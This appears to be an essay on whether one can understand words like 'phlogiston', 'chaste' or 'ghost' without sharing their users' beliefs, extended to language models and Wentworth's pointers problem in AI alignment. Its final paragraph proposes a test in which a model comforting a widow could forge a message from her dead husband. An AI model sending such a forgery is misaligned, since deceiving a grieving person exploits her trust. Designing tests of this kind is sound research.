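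Inferentialists explain a word's meaning by the inferences that speakers make with it. Muehlebach (2021) argues that philosophers have rejected the inferentialist account of derogatory words too quickly. The inferentialist Robert Brandom thinks that using "Boche" commits a speaker to the inference from being German to being cruel, and that people who reject the inference should refuse to use the word. In a story Brandom tells, a prosecutor asks Oscar Wilde whether a text is blasphemous, and Wilde, who plainly knew what the word meant, answers that "blasphemous" is not one of his words.

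### Agreement about most things

The American philosopher Donald Davidson had a more general argument for agreement. He imagined an interpreter who meets speakers of an unknown language and can observe only which sentences they hold true, and when. Whether a speaker holds a sentence true depends on both what it means and what the speaker believes, and the interpreter knows neither. To begin, she has to assume that the speakers are mostly right about the things around them, which in practice means assuming that they mostly agree with her. Davidson called this the principle of charity. He thought interpretation required it, because a creature whose beliefs came out as mostly false would give us no reason to think it had beliefs at all.

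The same thing happens between speakers of one language. In one of Davidson's examples, a ketch sails past and your companion, who has good eyesight and a clear view, calls it a handsome yawl. Ketches and yawls both have two masts but differ in where the smaller one stands. Your companion more likely learned the words differently than misjudged the mast's position.

Davidson asked whether ancient people who supposedly believed the earth was flat were thinking about the earth at all, if they shared hardly any of our other beliefs about it. A critic might raise the same doubt about Priestley. Nearly everything he wrote about phlogiston was false, so perhaps the historian should look for an interpretation that makes him right more often.

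Philip Kitcher suggested in 1978 that Priestley's phrase "dephlogisticated air" referred to something in some uses but not in others. When Priestley described how it felt to breathe dephlogisticated air, he was talking about the gas he had collected, so the phrase referred to oxygen and his description could be true. When he used the phrase to mean any air from which phlogiston had been removed, it referred to nothing. This seems right, and it means that even a sympathetic interpreter has to attribute some false beliefs to Priestley.

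Richard Grandy argued in 1973 that interpreters should aim to attribute intelligible beliefs to speakers rather than true ones. In his example, Paul arrives at a party and says that the man with a martini is a philosopher. Paul can see a man drinking water from a martini glass, who isn't a philosopher. The only man with a real martini is out of sight in the garden, and he is a philosopher. Under the principle of charity, we should take Paul to mean the man in the garden, because that makes his statement true. But Paul doesn't know that man exists, and has made an easy mistake about the one in front of him. By Grandy's standard, Priestley's belief in phlogiston doesn't stop a historian from interpreting him, because the historian can see how a careful experimenter with his evidence would have come to believe in it.

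Ludwig Wittgenstein also thought that communication requires agreement in judgments as well as in definitions. He compared this to measurement. Two people can agree on what a metre is and how to use a ruler, but if they got wildly different results every time they measured a table, neither would be measuring. He also described a pupil who learns to add 2 repeatedly and does so correctly up to 1,000, then continues with 1,004 and 1,008 and insists he is going on in the same way. No definition can prevent this, because the pupil could misapply it too.

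These arguments require a lot of agreement, but not agreement about any particular thing. Two claims are easy to confuse here:

- For each belief that a community holds, an outsider could reject that belief and still understand the community.
- An outsider could reject every belief that a community holds and still understand the community.

Even if someone can understand a word without sharing any particular one of its users' commitments, it doesn't follow that they can understand it while sharing none of them. Similarly, a committee of nine with a quorum of five can meet if any one member is absent, but not if all of them are.

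The historian rejects Priestley's claims about phlogiston but agrees with him that candles go out in sealed jars, that mice need air and that mercury is a metal. Most of what they agree on is stated in the old words of T, which Lewis assumed everyone understands. If she also disagreed with Priestley about candles, mice and jars, the Carnap sentence would not help her understand "phlogiston". Davidson and Wittgenstein may well be right that there is a limit to how much someone can disagree with a word's users and still understand it, but merely denying that phlogiston exists is far from that limit.

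Brandom's theory explains why an interpreter needs commitments of her own. He compares conversation to a game in which each player keeps score of what everyone, including herself, is committed to. When Priestley announces that a jar contains dephlogisticated air, a historian adds to Priestley's score that a candle will burn brightly in it. She can do this without accepting that phlogiston exists. But she relies on her own commitments to identify the gas as oxygen, and so can report that he believed *of oxygen* that it was air without phlogiston. A scorekeeper with no commitments could report Priestley's belief only in the terms he used himself.

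Jorgensen's *Understanding as Endorsing an Inference* (2008) argues that Brandom can answer Williamson by appealing to inferences from one person's point of view to another's. For example, a listener who hears a soldier call Hans a Boche can infer that the soldier is committed to Hans being cruel. She understands the word by making that inference, without having to conclude that Hans is cruel. This is a good answer, but it gives up the idea that understanding a word means endorsing its inferences oneself, and keeps only the idea that it means knowing what its users endorse.

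### Words that praise and blame

So far the disputed commitments have mostly been beliefs about what exists, but words such as "chaste" and "cruel" also involve approval or disapproval. Bernard Williams (1985) called such concepts thick because they both describe and evaluate, unlike thin concepts such as *good* and *wrong*.

An outsider who understands what a community means by "chaste" should be able to apply the word to new cases, such as a widow who remarries within a month or an engaged couple who write each other explicit letters. John McDowell argued around 1980 that this might be impossible for someone who had no sense of why the community admired chastity. The acts it counts as chaste may have nothing in common that an outsider could describe without using the idea of chastity. If so, the outsider can't first learn a neutral description of those acts and then add approval separately.

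The case for requiring shared commitments is weaker than it first appears. McDowell thought the outsider had to try to make sense of the admiration, not to feel it. Williams likewise thought an anthropologist could learn to follow and anticipate a community's use of a thick concept by imaginatively adopting its outlook, without coming to use the concept himself. An atheist who has read many novels about convents can make a good guess about the letters.

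Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith made a more fundamental objection in 2000. They argued that because people learn evaluative words from a limited number of examples and then agree about many new ones, there must be some pattern in the cases for people to pick up. A defender of McDowell can reply that there is a pattern, but that only someone with the right sensibility will notice it. If so, a system that can detect very complicated patterns but has no feelings about chastity should still go wrong in unfamiliar cases. A language model that predicted a community's judgments about new cases as well as its members did would be evidence against this reply, unless the model had acquired the sensibility along with the pattern.

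J. L. Mackie's error theory, set out in a 1977 book, is the moral counterpart of disbelief in phlogiston. Mackie thought that when people call an act wrong, they attribute to it an objective property that gives everyone a reason not to do it, whatever they want. He thought no such property exists and that all claims that an act is wrong are therefore false. He could hardly have argued this without understanding "wrong". In Carnap's terms, he accepted that if anything satisfies the moral theory, wrongness does.

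Opponents can reply that objectivity was never essential to the concept. Whether they are right depends on which assumptions belong in T, which is Papineau's puzzle again. Lewis wrote in 1989 that, strictly speaking, Mackie was right about values but, loosely speaking, the name could apply to something that deserved it imperfectly. Both sides accept that a competent speaker can believe that "wrong" refers to nothing.

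An amoralist agrees that lying to his grandmother is wrong but has no inclination to avoid it. Philosophers known as internalists think that he can't really be making a moral judgment, because such judgments always bring some motivation, even if other desires outweigh it. On R. M. Hare's account, he may be using "wrong" in inverted commas, to mean what other people call wrong. David Brink replied in the 1980s that we can easily imagine someone who sincerely judges that an act is wrong and doesn't care.

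Michael Smith (1994) answered that the amoralist's fluency with moral words doesn't settle whether he makes moral judgments. His example is a woman, blind from birth, whose skin is connected to a machine that lets her feel which surfaces reflect red light. She can use colour words as reliably as anyone, but people will still disagree about whether she has fully mastered them. Nobody denies that she knows what other people call red. Similarly, internalists don't deny that the amoralist knows what other people call wrong, but they dispute whether he makes moral judgments of his own.

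Research on psychopaths offers some evidence on how far people can know what others call wrong without caring about it. James Blair reported in 1995 that psychopaths in British institutions failed to distinguish moral wrongs, such as hitting someone, from breaches of convention, such as talking in class. Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) gave 109 American prisoners a version of the task that made it harder to choose answers just to impress, and found that their overall psychopathy scores didn't predict how well they did. The second result suggests that people can have at least this much moral knowledge without the usual feelings.

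### Whether a model's words refer

A language model might use "phlogiston" and "oxygen" with equal fluency without referring to anything by either word. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable and learns to imitate the two people talking over it. The octopus couldn't pick out a coconut, however well it imitated them, because it has never encountered the things they talk about.

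Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) reply in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* that reference depends less on acquaintance than this suggests. Suppose a student called Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, a false claim that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. (Kurt Gödel proved this.) If Luke repeats the sentence in a text message, he says something false about Peano. His only substantive belief about Peano fits Gödel, but the name still refers to Peano when Luke uses it, because he got it from a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, the name would refer to nobody.

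Models' training text has the same kind of history. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that the important question is whether a model belongs to our linguistic community, and they leave the answer open. They consider the objection that members must be willing to draw the community's usual inferences. If membership requires this, they think models are well placed to qualify, since models learn connections between words best. They find it harder to say whether a model can intend, even implicitly, to use words as the community does.

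Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald (2024) compare models to libraries and librarians. A library's sentences about phlogiston are meaningful because people wrote them, but the library has no opinion about phlogiston. Mandelkern and Linzen hold that a model's words can refer even if the model is not a member of our community, because its output depends on whether its training text was intelligible. Lederman and Mahowald think the comparison with a library fails when a model coins a new name for a new thing, since no earlier author gave that name its reference. Such cases would be easier to explain if models had beliefs and intentions, as librarians do.

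Whether a model's word refers does not depend on whether the model believes it does. If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, "Peano" in a model's output refers to Peano even if training has convinced the model that he was a hoax. "Vulcan" refers to no planet even if training has convinced the model that there is one, because the name traces back to Le Verrier's calculations and not to a planet. So an argument that models' words refer does not show that models can tell which of their words do not refer.

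Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, think that Bender and Koller put too much weight on reference. People understand "perpetual motion machine" and "aphid-sized accordion" although neither exists. Even with postage stamps, which do exist, we know what would count as one because we know how stamps relate to payment, letters and delivery, not because we are acquainted with them. We could therefore recognise stamps made of glass, stamps too small to see, or scents that intelligent ants put on their letters. Piantadosi and Hill take the meaning of a word to come mainly from relations like these, which they call its conceptual role, and treat reference as one optional part of it. They argue that text gives models good evidence about conceptual roles. For example, models trained only on text have recovered much of the geometry of colours, such as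 which colours are close to which, and in that respect they resemble Smith's blind woman.

The conceptual role view explains how a model could understand "phlogiston", but not how it could keep understanding separate from belief. If a word's meaning is its whole role, that role includes whether its user believes the thing exists. Priestley inferred from a burning candle that phlogiston was escaping, and Lavoisier didn't, so they would have meant different things by the word, and Lavoisier wouldn't have contradicted Priestley. To avoid this, a defender of the view needs to say which part of the role fixes the meaning. The Carnap sentence is an obvious candidate, because both men accepted what phlogiston would do if it existed. A researcher who trained a model out of its belief in phlogiston should therefore expect those conditional inferences to stay the same.

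Brandom's account tests models differently because it requires an interpreter to have commitments of her own. A pretrained network that only continued other people's texts might track Priestley's commitments very well without having any itself. Some people who think of chatbots as playing roles would say the same of a finished assistant. But a model can report that Priestley believed of oxygen that it was air without phlogiston, and that wording requires a commitment to oxygen's existence from some source. To test whether the commitment is the model's own, researchers could ask for such reports about disputes too recent or obscure for any historian to have written the answer, and check whether the model's choice of terms agrees with the bets and decisions it makes elsewhere.

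### Valuing the happiness of ghosts

A system that helps people has to deal with what they want as well as what they believe, and people sometimes want things for beings that don't exist. *The Pointers Problem*, a 2020 essay by AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, raises this difficulty. Suppose a widow wants her late husband's ghost to be happy. She doesn't just want to think that he is happy. What should an AI system do for her if there are no ghosts?

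Wentworth states the problem for an idealised agent that chooses actions to maximise

E[u(X)]

Here X stands for the variables in the agent's model of the world, u for how much the agent values each way they might turn out, and E for the average over its uncertainty. Most of these variables are latent, meaning the agent infers them instead of observing them. People care about trees, friends and strangers' happiness, not patterns of light on the retina. They also care about the actual values of these variables and not their own estimates, as when a mother wants her son to be happy, not just to look happy in photographs.

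An AI system with a better model of the world may have no variable that corresponds to one in a person's model. If it uses the widow's model, which includes the ghost, it will make bad predictions, but its own model has no ghost variable to use as an input to u. Wentworth asks what it would mean to learn a function of someone's latent variables without adopting that person's model of the world.

The Ramsey and Carnap sentences partly answer this. The system can learn G(x), the role that ghosts play in the widow's thinking, without believing that anything satisfies it. It then knows that if anything did, she would want that thing to be happy, which is enough to predict that she will leave her husband's chair empty at dinner and refuse to sell the house. In this sense, a system can know what she values without sharing her belief, just as the historian can know what Priestley would infer.

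Understanding what the widow means by "ghost" isn't enough to decide how to help her. A helper can distinguish between making the mother's son happy and making her think he is, but in the widow's case can change only what she thinks. Following Lewis, we might look for the nearest real thing to the ghost, such as her memory of her husband or the wishes he expressed while alive. But the facts don't settle whether either is near enough, and she might reasonably say that she meant neither. A helper might instead ask what she would want if she stopped believing in ghosts. She might then want to be told the truth now, or be glad that nobody had told her.

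Many human values don't raise this difficulty. Wentworth points out that even an alien with a very different model of the world would find the pattern we call "tree" useful for prediction. The difficulty is worst for values that depend on gods, spirits or, if Mackie is right, objective wrongness.

Predicting people's values is hard even when the things they value all exist. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx notes that people care about far more than their actions can reveal, so a system has to predict most of their values from a small sample. A system that predicted them perfectly would know what people value, but might not value it, or value anything. A fraudulent medium, for example, has to know what a widow wants, and uses that knowledge to sell her séances. Abram Demski observes in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, a 2021 follow-up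 to Wentworth's essay, that even after solving several versions of the problem, we would still have to get the system to do what we would want.

Valuing what the widow values could also mean two things. A system might want her husband's ghost to be happy, which makes sense only if it believes in the ghost. Or it might want things to go well for her by standards she would accept, which requires no belief in ghosts. Her friends usually share her values in the second sense, and can set a place for her husband at dinner out of concern for her.

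A researcher could test whether a model cares about the widow or merely understands her by asking it to comfort her and giving it an opportunity to forge a message from her husband. Both kinds of model should predict that the message would comfort her if she believed it and outrage her if she found out it was fake. If she would never find out, only a model that gives weight to what she wants, and not just to how she feels, should refrain from sending it.
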